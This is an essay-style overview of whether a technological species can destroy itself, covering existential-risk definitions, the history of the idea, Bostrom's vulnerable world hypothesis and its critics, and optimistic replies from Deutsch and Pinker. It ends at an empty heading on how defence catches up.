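# Whether a technological species can destroy itself with its own inventions, and how it might steer away

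## What the question means and where it came from

Technological self-destruction is the possibility that a species wipes itself out with the same abilities that let it master its surroundings. Humans are the only known technological species and have not destroyed themselves, so most of the argument relies on near misses, models and guesses about inventions that do not exist yet. Nuclear weapons made the idea concrete in 1945. Later writers added engineered diseases, self-copying machines and artificial intelligence as possible causes, and astronomers began to ask whether species on other planets have destroyed themselves.

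People who take the question seriously disagree about where the danger lies. Some think uncontrolled invention ends in disaster almost regardless of what anyone intends. Others answer that technology has made civilisation safer, since vaccines and telescopes let a society survive things it otherwise could not. Still others see the danger in the motives and institutions of the people who use the inventions. A person can hold more than one of these views. BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Wild Cards*, for instance, attributes the greatest present risks to scientific progress and predicts that the same progress will supply powerful remedies.

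### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

"The end of civilisation" can refer to several different events. Extinction means that every member of the species dies. Civilisational collapse is a worldwide loss of population, production and institutions, from which the survivors may or may not recover. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of what the species' future could have held. That definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) of outcomes that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

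Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote about the next world war in *The Atomic Bomb*. Russell (1945) expected it to wipe out every large city, along with the laboratories and the seats of government, and to leave small farming communities living on local produce as in the Dark Ages. This would be a collapse without extinction. Whether it would also be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the farmers' descendants rebuild over the next few thousand years. If they never do, the species will have lost most of its future, even though people go on living.

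An existential catastrophe can happen without a collapse. In a short essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom imagined a totalitarian world government that uses surveillance and mind-control technology to prevent any reform or rebellion. Such a regime could keep cities running and people fed, but it would still be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever. Bostrom uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people yet fall far short of ending the species.

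Writers have confused these events from the start. Russell warned that without some common sense "we shall all perish", but then described the survivors. Two years later, The Spectator (1947) reported a talk by Lord Russell in which atomic bombs exterminate the human race, except perhaps for a few Patagonians and some Eskimos, though the confusion there may have been the columnist's. The distinction matters because the two claims need different evidence. Showing that a war would destroy every city is enough to establish collapse, but establishing extinction also requires an argument that the scattered survivors would die out. On that point, Bostrom says only that people in stone-age conditions may or may not be hardier than other animals.

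### Natural and homegrown risk

A natural risk is one that would exist without the species' technology, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption. A homegrown risk, often called "anthropogenic" in the literature, is one that the species' technology or activity creates, such as nuclear war.

Many cases are mixed. A virus that passes from bats to people without any laboratory involved is natural, but aircraft can carry it to most large cities within weeks. In a world of footpaths and sailing ships, it might die out in one valley or take years to reach another continent. One way to divide the risk is to count the part that would exist without the technology as natural and the rest as homegrown.

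Technology can also reduce the danger a species faces. Bostrom's IEET essay mentions NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which maps asteroids wider than a kilometre. With enough warning, a rocket carrying a nuclear charge might push one aside. A technological species may therefore face less danger from asteroids than its ancestors did, although this defence would put a nuclear weapon into space.

Bostrom uses "risk" to mean a probability given what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might start a runaway reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Russell's article mentions a similar fear, that an atomic explosive might destroy the whole planet along with the enemy. Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, even though physicists now know that it could not have ignited the atmosphere. In this sense of the word,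 better physics can eliminate a risk even if the device doesn't change. People with different information can also assign different risks to the same device, and many of the numbers in this field differ for that reason.

### Dual use and the offence-defence balance

A dual-use technology is one whose beneficial and destructive uses rest on the same knowledge or tools. For example, farmers spread ammonium nitrate on fields as fertiliser, and the same compound goes into explosives for quarries and bombs. A government can monitor who buys it, but can't keep the fertiliser and abolish the explosive. Bostrom argues that engineers could in principle use nuclear technology only for reactors, but that in practice it is very hard to stop it from leading to weapons, then an arms race, then large arsenals on hair-trigger alert.

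The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing or containing that harm. Stone-throwing favours the attacker, because a boy with a stone can break any shop window in the street, and the shopkeepers must shutter all of them to stop him. Counterfeiting favours the defender, because a forger needs presses, special paper and skill, while a cashier can check a banknote under a lamp in two seconds.

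Dual-use technology is frightening mainly when attack is also easier than defence. Bostrom's example is molecular nanotechnology, by which he means bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter. He judged a destructive robot considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, and noted that its builders would need no rare isotopes or large, visible factories. He therefore expected a period when the weapon existed but the defence did not. Nobody has built either, so he was guessing how hard each would be to develop. There is stronger evidence for his biological example. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed half of even the vaccinated animals.

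### How small annual risks add up

Let p be the annual risk, meaning the probability that a given catastrophe happens in one year. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − p. If p stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 0.1% a year this gives about 9.5% in a century and 63% in a thousand years. (Simply adding 0.1% a thousand times would give 100%, which is wrong because it counts every history with two or more catastrophes more than once.)

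An early example of this reasoning is *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973) by Sebastian von Hoerner, a German radio astronomer who worked in the United States. He supposed that weapon systems become obsolete about every seven years, and that each changeover from one balance of power to the next carries a 10% chance of war. War is then more likely than not to have happened after 46 years, because 0.9^n falls to one half when n is about 6.6, and 6.6 changeovers at seven years each take 46 years. That amounts to an annual risk of roughly 1.5%. By 2019, 46 years after publication, there had been no nuclear war between the great powers. This is only weak evidence against the 10% figure, since on his assumptions peace had an even chance of lasting that long.

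The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that p is constant. If the risk of extinction is 10% this century and stays there, extinction becomes practically certain over enough centuries. If it instead halves every century, the total risk over all future time is just under 19%. The danger this century is the same in both cases, but in the second the species will probably survive. So for the very long run, whether p falls can matter more than how large it is now. If the species can recover from a catastrophe, "at least one" means a setback, after which history continues with a new p.

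### How the idea developed

H. G. Wells described an atomic war in *The World Set Free* in 1914, and Russell predicted in 1923 that research on the atom would probably lead to deadlier explosives than any yet known. Russell added a political diagnosis in an article that the Glasgow newspaper *Forward* printed on 18 August 1945. He was in the middle of writing it when news of Nagasaki reached him. He argued that either war or civilisation must end, and that ending war would take an international authority with control of all uranium and the sole power to make the new bombs. He then called this utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would consent. As a less desirable alternative, he considered American-enforced disarmament of nearly everyone else, which would involve one or two short wars. He was right that other powers would soon have the bomb (the Soviet Union tested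 one in 1949, Britain in 1952), but the war he expected to destroy the cities has not happened.

In his 1961 *Science* article, "The Search for Signals from Other Civilizations", von Hoerner extended the question to any technological species and estimated that such species last 6,500 years on average. He thought that the struggle for domination and the desire for an easy life had driven science forward on Earth, and that the first leads to destruction and the second to mental or physical decay. He also thought a species might lose interest in science and stop sending signals.

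Astronomers cared about the figure because the number of civilisations they could hope to hear from depends on how long each one lasts. The American astronomer Carl Sagan thought von Hoerner too gloomy. Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, set out two extremes. A civilisation might destroy itself within a century of learning to communicate across space, or it might learn to live with itself and last a hundred million years or more. With his guesses for the other quantities, the short lifetime gave fewer than ten civilisations in the Galaxy and the long one more than ten million. He supposed that at least a few per cent of civilisations avoid early self-destruction, because this "seems more reasonable to me", and so settled on about a million. In terms of the formula, Sagan's p is high for about a hundred years and close to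 zero afterwards. This is very different from assuming a constant risk, and just as hard to check.

*Intelligent Life in the Universe* (Shklovskii and Sagan, 1966) brought the argument to general readers. Sagan had expanded a book by the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii to about twice its length. They identified the average lifetime of a civilisation as the main source of uncertainty in the equation for counting civilisations, since nobody could estimate it to within several powers of ten. Astronomers still discuss the idea. Westby and Conselice, quoted in Science News' *Self-destructive civilizations may doom our search for alien intelligence*, suggest that "the ability to self-destroy" may be the key aspect of intelligent life.

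By 1973 von Hoerner had also begun to worry about the measures a species might take to survive. A species that gives survival absolute priority might regulate itself into irreversible stagnation, the "crisis to end all crises". Under the definition above, that could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. His paper also illustrates the limits of extrapolation. The curve that best fitted two thousand years of world population ran to infinity in 2026, so he concluded that something drastic had to change, through either effort or suffering. Population growth has since slowed without the general calamity he feared.

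In 2000, Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could copy themselves, and that small groups could work on them without rare materials or large plants. Russell had worried about governments, but Joy also worried about individuals and ordinary commercial research. He proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research.

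Two years later Bostrom gave the subject its vocabulary. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called those that are both global and terminal "existential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover. He argued that people normally learn to manage dangers by trial and error, but cannot do this with existential risks because the first error would leave no one able to learn from it. He later proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

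Later writers estimated the odds. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord considered the hazards one at a time and estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in six, nearly all of it from human causes.

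Such figures are easy to misread side by side because they cover different events and periods. Rees's estimate was about civilisation, so it includes a collapse that falls short of extinction. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie, whom Bostrom's IEET essay cites next to Rees, put the risk of human extinction above 30% over five hundred years. Converted to a constant annual risk, Rees's odds come to about 0.7% and Leslie's to at least 0.07%, though Leslie's are for a far worse event. None of these figures comes from measurement. Bostrom, who thought it misguided to go below 25%, concedes that such estimates involve "a large helping of subjective judgment", and he adds that people who believe the risk is large are more likely to write books about it.

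## The view that uncontrolled invention ends in disaster

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the most developed argument for this view. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, a discovery or a technology. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones do moderate harm or mix good with bad. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humans have drawn many white balls, some grey ones and so far no black one. Nobody can put a ball back, because a society can't un-invent something. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, someone will eventually draw it.

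Bostrom counts ideologies and ways of organising people as technologies, along with machines. He counts only cases where a civilisation falls to its own invention. European ships and weapons ruined many indigenous societies in the Americas and Australia, but those societies had not invented them. The nearest cases he finds are local ones such as Easter Island, where, according to Jared Diamond, the islanders cut down their own forests and suffered as a result.

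### Easy nukes

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had called the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, arranged in the right way.

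The idea of an easily made nuclear weapon is less far-fetched than it sounds, because the energy itself is cheap. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that a one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, and that the same amount of electricity would cost roughly $50,000 at wholesale prices. The hard part is the fissile material, and physicists could find out whether there was an easier route only by doing the physics.

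In Bostrom's story, Szilard first tries secrecy. Other physicists will soon have the same idea, so he must persuade the ones closest to it to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. The real Szilard did ask colleagues to hold back their work on fission, and he had some success, but others wanted to publish or thought openness sacred. Partial success isn't enough when a single leak is fatal. Suppose a thousand people know the secret and each has a 1% chance of disclosing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

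Szilard and Einstein then persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The government can't explain the ban without giving the secret away, so it has to defend an extraordinary measure in politics and in court without its best argument. Physics departments close, and the students and professors who have lost their field try to guess the danger. Some guess correctly, and a few tell their friends to show that they know. Someone who objects to the ban publishes on principle, much as the magazine *The Progressive* printed hydrogen-bomb secrets in 1979 despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Even if nobody in the United States talks, physicists in other countries will make the discovery themselves.

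The government could also try to get rid of the materials. Hardly anyone would accept this before an attack, but they might after a few cities had been destroyed. Metal is too important to give up. The police could confiscate windows and close the glassworks, but broken glass would remain for decades, and people would hide their batteries before the police arrived. Extortionists, nihilists and the curious would still find enough for a bomb. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under close surveillance and harsh punishments for possession. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb. The danger returns if the survivors' descendants learn to make glass and generators again.

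The story makes a persuasive case that export rules, treaties and inspections can limit nuclear weapons only because the material needed to make them is scarce. If it were easy to get, these controls would all fail together. But the story gives no evidence that anything so destructive could really be that easy to make.

### The hypothesis and its threshold

Bostrom calls the idea that the urn contains at least one black ball the vulnerable world hypothesis. His precise version drops the urn. If technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". A world in that condition has three features:

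- Limited preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. There is no reliable way to make states cooperate on worldwide problems, especially when their vital security interests are involved.
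- Diverse motivations. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The present world has all three features. The term "semi-anarchic" fits a world with police forces and treaties because even well-run states don't prevent every murder.

"Devastation" here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% is about 1.2 billion people. That share is more than twice the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by 15% at most, and the world recovered most of the loss within a few years.

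Bostrom's hypothesis covers disasters short of extinction because he wanted to know when a danger would justify drastic changes in policing and world order. People who dislike surveillance might well accept a lot of it to prevent a nuclear holocaust, even one that left survivors. The hypothesis could therefore be true without the species destroying itself, since a billion people could die and the rest could recover within a century. Bostrom also defines a stronger version in which the result is an existential catastrophe, but evidence for the ordinary version isn't necessarily evidence for the stronger one.

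He considers even the ordinary version an open question, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Bostrom and van der Merwe also leave the question open in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter account for general readers.

The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed. A vulnerability can close if someone develops an affordable defence, or if society loses the ability to make the weapon. Civilisation can also leave the default condition, which Bostrom thinks would take far stronger policing and global governance. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a certain kind of black ball, or civilisation-destroying technology, turns up. Readers sometimes miss this condition and take him to be demanding surveillance outright.

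### Four ways for the world to be vulnerable

Easy nukes is an example of what Bostrom calls a type-1 vulnerability, where destruction is so easy that the apocalyptic residual, the people no punishment would deter, makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Several hundred of them could cause the devastation by each destroying a city, without cooperating or knowing of each other.

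A technology that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The motive exists, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

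Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many people each attacker could kill. He treats a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion and everyone as roughly equally likely. The number of attackers needed to kill 15% of humanity could therefore be anything from one to over a thousand. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, that gap covers about a tenth of the range.

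In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed group. People join and leave it, and he suspects that totalitarian regimes and ideologies produce a significant share of its members. His main example is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth, but a fictional case isn't evidence of how often this happens. The general point is sensible, but by Bostrom's arithmetic the risk would change little even if a government's conduct doubled or halved the residual.

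In a type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because neither expected to find all of the other's missile submarines. Attacking first was therefore close to suicide. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that one explosion could destroy many warheads over a wide area, and that missile launches were very hard to detect. Whoever fired first would then have come through relatively unscathed. Even if neither government wanted a war, each would have had a reason to fire sooner, because it knew the other might fire out of fear. This scenario may not be very far from what happened. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet claimed that for a time American forces knew exactly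 where the Soviet submarines were, in port or at sea.

In a type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly harmful because they benefit from it, and the combined effect is devastating. None of them needs to be powerful. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Each driver still benefits from driving and adds almost nothing to the problem. To show how small the incentive could be, he imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their yearly income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people, given how little most people give to global charity.

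Bostrom admits that this example is far-fetched. If the climate were that sensitive to carbon dioxide, the much higher levels of the distant past would probably have prevented complex life from evolving as it did. He suggests chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a closer case. These industrial gases damage the ozone layer and trap a lot of heat, and one can imagine an economy that needed far more of them. But governments phased out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol without a world government to force them. The default condition doesn't rule out solving a problem of this kind, though giving up CFCs was much easier than giving up fossil fuels.

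### Accidents and bad calculations

Bostrom added type 0 for technologies with a hidden danger that causes devastation nobody intends. The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere dates from 1942, when Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American bomb, realised that the explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. He wondered whether it could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The Trinity test of 1945 confirmed this. A report on the problem, which Bostrom dates to 1946, found it unreasonable to expect the reaction between nitrogen nuclei to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

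American scientists calculated that Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen-bomb test, would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that only one of the fuel's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute, but lithium-7 contributed more. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Bostrom thinks it lucky that the scientists made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one. If nuclear explosions could ignite the atmosphere, and if that had been as easy to overlook as the lithium-7, all life on Earth would have ended in 1945. Two calculations are too few to give an error rate, of course, and physicists had a stronger reason to check the one on which everyone's life depended. But the comparison supports a more general point about tiny probabilities. Let p be the calculated chance of disaster, e the chance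 that the calculation contains a serious flaw, and q the chance of disaster if it does. The overall chance is

(1 − e)p + eq

Suppose p is one in a billion, while e and q are each one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Bostrom's clearest example of type 0 is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle collider starts a process that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, and he agrees that the outcome would be very surprising, but he thinks it would be much more likely to result from a flaw in their analysis than from bad luck. Some physicists have also been careless about what counts as negligible. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* criticises a team that initially described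 a risk of about 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth as "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, as in 2000, that risk amounts to 600,000 expected deaths.

But this reasoning could stop any experiment, because any calculation might contain a hidden flaw. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) discusses this problem as "Pascal's mugging", in which many extremely unlikely hypotheses with enormous stakes make rational decisions impossible. The paper calls for a defensible lower bound on the probability, and a search for rival hypotheses that are just as alarming, before the stakes decide the matter. Teller's worry did involve a physical mechanism that physicists could investigate.

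Bostrom also doubts that igniting the atmosphere would have been a pure accident. If the calculations had left a 1% chance of ignition, and ten more years of study would have settled the question, the project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. That would be type 2a, because rivalry would have driven the decision. Bostrom reserves type 0 for cases in which people would proceed even if they were well coordinated, wrongly expecting more benefit than harm.

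### Has humanity been lucky?

Bostrom explains the absence of a black ball so far by saying "We have just been lucky", because people haven't been especially careful or wise about technology. That doesn't quite follow, since a careless species would also survive if the urn held no black balls. Someone who walks across a field blindfolded is lucky to survive only if the field is mined. Ćirković remarks that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science. To prove it here, Bostrom would need to know what is in the urn.

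His argument is stronger for nuclear weapons. One can call an outcome lucky if, given what people knew beforehand, it might easily have been worse. In 1933 nobody knew what a bomb would require, and even much later experts could be badly wrong. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at Annapolis, said the atomic bomb would never go off. If a knowledgeable man could overestimate the difficulty, others could have underestimated how easy it might be. But this kind of luck comes from ignorance, since bombs were always going to need fissile material, whatever anyone believed.

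The Cold War is different because its events could have gone another way. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate, based on near misses, that the two superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom also cites the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who thought the risk was always very low. Near misses are better evidence than survival alone, since they show how many things had to go right. But they don't settle the dispute, because a sceptic can see each one as a safeguard that worked.

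The opposite inference, that long survival makes black balls unlikely, is weak as well. Most inventions of the last ten thousand years, such as pots and ploughs, could never have ended a civilisation. Suppose that only twenty inventions so far were powerful enough to do it, and that each had a 3% chance of being black. Humanity would still have had a 54% chance of getting through all twenty. There is also a selection effect, because an extinct species can't look back at its record. (At Bostrom's threshold this effect is weaker, since most people could survive a devastation and would certainly remember it.)

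Another argument for safety is that if a very easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen discusses this argument using Ice-9, an imaginary form of water that freezes any ordinary water it touches. He answers that water molecules have so many possible arrangements that almost none of them have occurred by chance, even over billions of years. Someone who understands water could deliberately search for the dangerous arrangements.

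Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Nothing ordinarily burns there, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire. Then a chemist produces some oxygen and a strong spark. The magnesium burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sands. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so this may not work as described, but it is still a good illustration of how a world could seem safe as long as its inhabitants didn't understand it.

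### When is "at some point"?

Nielsen concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis isn't empirically testable in the usual sense, since it covers all possible future technologies. If humanity reaches the year 2500 without a devastation, someone who believes the hypothesis can still say that the dangerous technology hasn't been invented yet. A catastrophe wouldn't prove the hypothesis either, because it would show only that devastation happened, not that it was extremely likely. In principle, the hypothesis would be false if technology developed as far as it can in a semi-anarchic world without ever reaching a stage that made devastation extremely likely, but nobody will be able to check that for a very long time.

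Bostrom replies that the concept is useful whether or not the hypothesis is true, because it helps people notice possibilities they would otherwise miss. Nielsen likes this answer, and thinks a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it isn't enough to base policy on. Bostrom writes that the hypothesis is a reason for surveillance and global governance, with a strength roughly proportional to its probability. Anyone who wants to act on it therefore needs at least a rough probability, and he doesn't give one.

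A more serious problem seems to be that Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how soon the devastation has to follow. Even a constant annual risk of 0.1% makes a devastating nuclear war almost certain within five thousand years. Without a time limit, then, existing arsenals may already be a black ball, and the hypothesis is true in a rather uninteresting way. If the devastation must come within a few years, as in the example of the five-person team and its pathogen, the claim is much bolder. It could also be tested in part, since events could disprove a forecast that a particular technology will kill a billion people within twenty years of its spread unless governments introduce new controls.

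Ćirković finds a different ambiguity in the words "if technological development continues". If a society could foresee which branches of technology are dangerous and develop only the others, technology would continue to develop without anyone drawing the black ball, and policing and global governance could remain as limited as they are now. He thinks Bostrom misses this possibility because the urn metaphor makes invention look essentially random.

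Bostrom concedes part of this. He says the plain urn can't represent a choice about which technologies to develop first, so he amends it. The balls might have textures that give clues to their colours, and elastic bands might join some of them, so that drawing one drags out others. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd reaching in for "gold and glory, and citations". The crowd seems to be his best answer to Ćirković, because a laboratory that leaves a suspicious ball alone can't stop another laboratory from taking it in a semi-anarchic world.

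### Whether a ball can be black on its own

How destructive a technology is depends partly on what else a society has, so calling a single invention a black ball leaves out part of what makes it dangerous. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less of a threat to a town with fire engines, building codes and materials that don't burn easily. Similarly, whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. In Bostrom's own example of European expansion, the ships and weapons that ruined societies overseas didn't ruin the countries that built them.

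The formal definition mostly avoids this problem, because it refers to a set of capabilities, which can include whatever defences exist at the time. Bostrom also says that vulnerabilities can begin and end. Easy nukes would become a vulnerability on the day someone discovered how to make them, and would stop being one when it became affordable to prevent nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. The claim is then that civilisation will at some stage have the means of destruction without an adequate defence. If no defence is possible, which he thinks may be true of nuclear weapons, the world stays vulnerable permanently unless it loses the technology.

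This makes the hypothesis clearer but harder to support. Each of Bostrom's scenarios assumes that the defence is missing: there is no shield against the glass-and-battery bomb, and nothing stops the pathogen after its release. He gives reasons to think such gaps are possible, but no general reason why one must be long enough and bad enough to cause disaster. For a real pathogen, that depends on how quickly people could detect it, make a vaccine and filter the air, compared with how quickly it spreads.

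## The view that progress protects more than it endangers

A black ball is dangerous because the weapon arrives before the defence. People who think progress protects more than it endangers accept that this can happen, but they expect defences to arrive sooner if knowledge grows faster. They add that a society that stops inventing remains exposed to any weapon it can't yet defend against. The physicist David Deutsch makes the philosophical case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and the psychologist Steven Pinker makes a more statistical one in *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

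### Stopping as a way to die

Deutsch argues that people can bring about anything the laws of physics allow, provided they know how. He therefore attributes whatever goes wrong to a lack of the knowledge to prevent it: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He doesn't predict that things will go well, because new problems keep arriving and a society may fail to solve one in time.

Deutsch thinks the societies most likely to fail are "static" ones, where customs and upbringing suppress new ideas so effectively that life hardly changes from one generation to the next. A static society can seem stable for centuries, but eventually it faces a drought, a disease or an invader that its customs can't deal with, and it has no practice in looking for new answers. He applies this to Easter Island, which Bostrom lists among the nearest cases to self-destruction. The islanders kept making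 almost identical statues while their forest disappeared, and Deutsch blames a culture that gave them no way to come up with a better idea.

He also objects to forecasts like Rees's even odds for civilisation. Nobody can know what people will discover later, so a forecaster who counts the dangers of future inventions tends to leave out the remedies. Deutsch recalls a prediction from around 1970 that colour television would soon use up the world's europium, a rare element in the screens' red phosphor. Manufacturers have since made billions of colour screens, mostly with a different technology.

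This argument is convincing against stopping for good, but it is much weaker as a case for going faster, because a problem can be soluble in principle and still kill everyone before anyone solves it. How soon stopping would be fatal also matters. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any one year. A static society that faced only those hazards could last a very long time, but a society that stopped today would keep its nuclear weapons. At a constant annual risk of 0.1%, it would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years, while the total risk over a ten-year pause would be only about 1%.

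### Falling deaths and rare attackers

Pinker points out that over roughly the last century, Americans became 92% less likely to die by fire and 95% less likely to die on the job. People noticed what was killing them and invented alarms, building codes and safer machines. He sees no reason for them to stop when the technology is new.

He argues that few people want to cause deliberate destruction and that most of those who do are bad at it. If many people were eager to kill strangers, every city would have bombings and sabotage every day, since the means are easy to get. He counts two successful biological attacks. The Rajneeshee cult in Oregon made 751 people ill and killed nobody, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. Following the technology writer Kevin Kelly, he adds that more powerful weapons usually take more people to make, and each extra person might botch the work or go to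 the police.

Kelly's rule fits the atomic bomb well, but "easy nukes" describes what happens if the rule fails. Pinker's record shows only what attackers have managed with the weapons available so far. Bostrom's guess of one would-be destroyer in a million is compatible with that record. It implies a few thousand such people worldwide, and they would rarely make the news because most would lack the skill or materials to do much.

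Pinker thinks warnings can do harm too. American fear of a "missile gap" that didn't exist helped drive the nuclear arms race, and fear of Iraqi weapons that didn't exist helped justify the invasion of 2003. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion preparing for the Y2K bug, which was expected to crash computers at the start of 2000, yet many countries and small businesses that hadn't prepared were fine. He also worries that people who expect doom give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they should focus on looking after themselves and the people they love. The survey doesn't show that warnings caused this attitude, and some of the Y2K repairs fixed real faults. The missile gap is a better example because the false alarm made the world more dangerous.

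A fall in average deaths is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. A catastrophe that would kill a billion people and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year kills a million people a year on average, but there is a 95% chance that fifty years of records would contain no example of it. Deaths from fires and accidents could fall throughout those fifty years whether or not the risk existed. Pinker partly accepts this. He says that the sizes of terrorist attacks follow a power law, which makes extreme attacks unlikely but not astronomically unlikely, and that the data on the largest attacks are too scattered to show how unlikely they are. He concludes that people should distrust numerical estimates of doom, but the same weakness in the data is also a reason to distrust reassuring estimates.

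### The Rees–Pinker bet

In 2017 Rees and Pinker bet $400 on the Long Bets website. Rees predicted that a single act of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Casualties could include people who needed hospital treatment. Mind Matters' *A science wager predicted COVID* quotes a June 2021 New Statesman article in which Rees recalled that some better-informed colleagues had thought a catastrophe more likely than he did.

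Covid-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, so the bet depends on where the virus came from. Rees wins if it escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it passed from animals to people without any laboratory involved. UnHerd reported after the deadline that the bet was still unsettled. Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, wrote in The Spectator's *Wuhan wager* that Pinker would probably get the money, though he thought this would be the wrong result.

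The outcome will be limited evidence either way. A laboratory accident would show that well-meant research can kill millions, but it would not show how many people want mass destruction. A natural origin would be only weak evidence that bioerror is rare, because even at an annual risk of 5%, there is an 81% chance of going four years without such an event.

### When defence catches up

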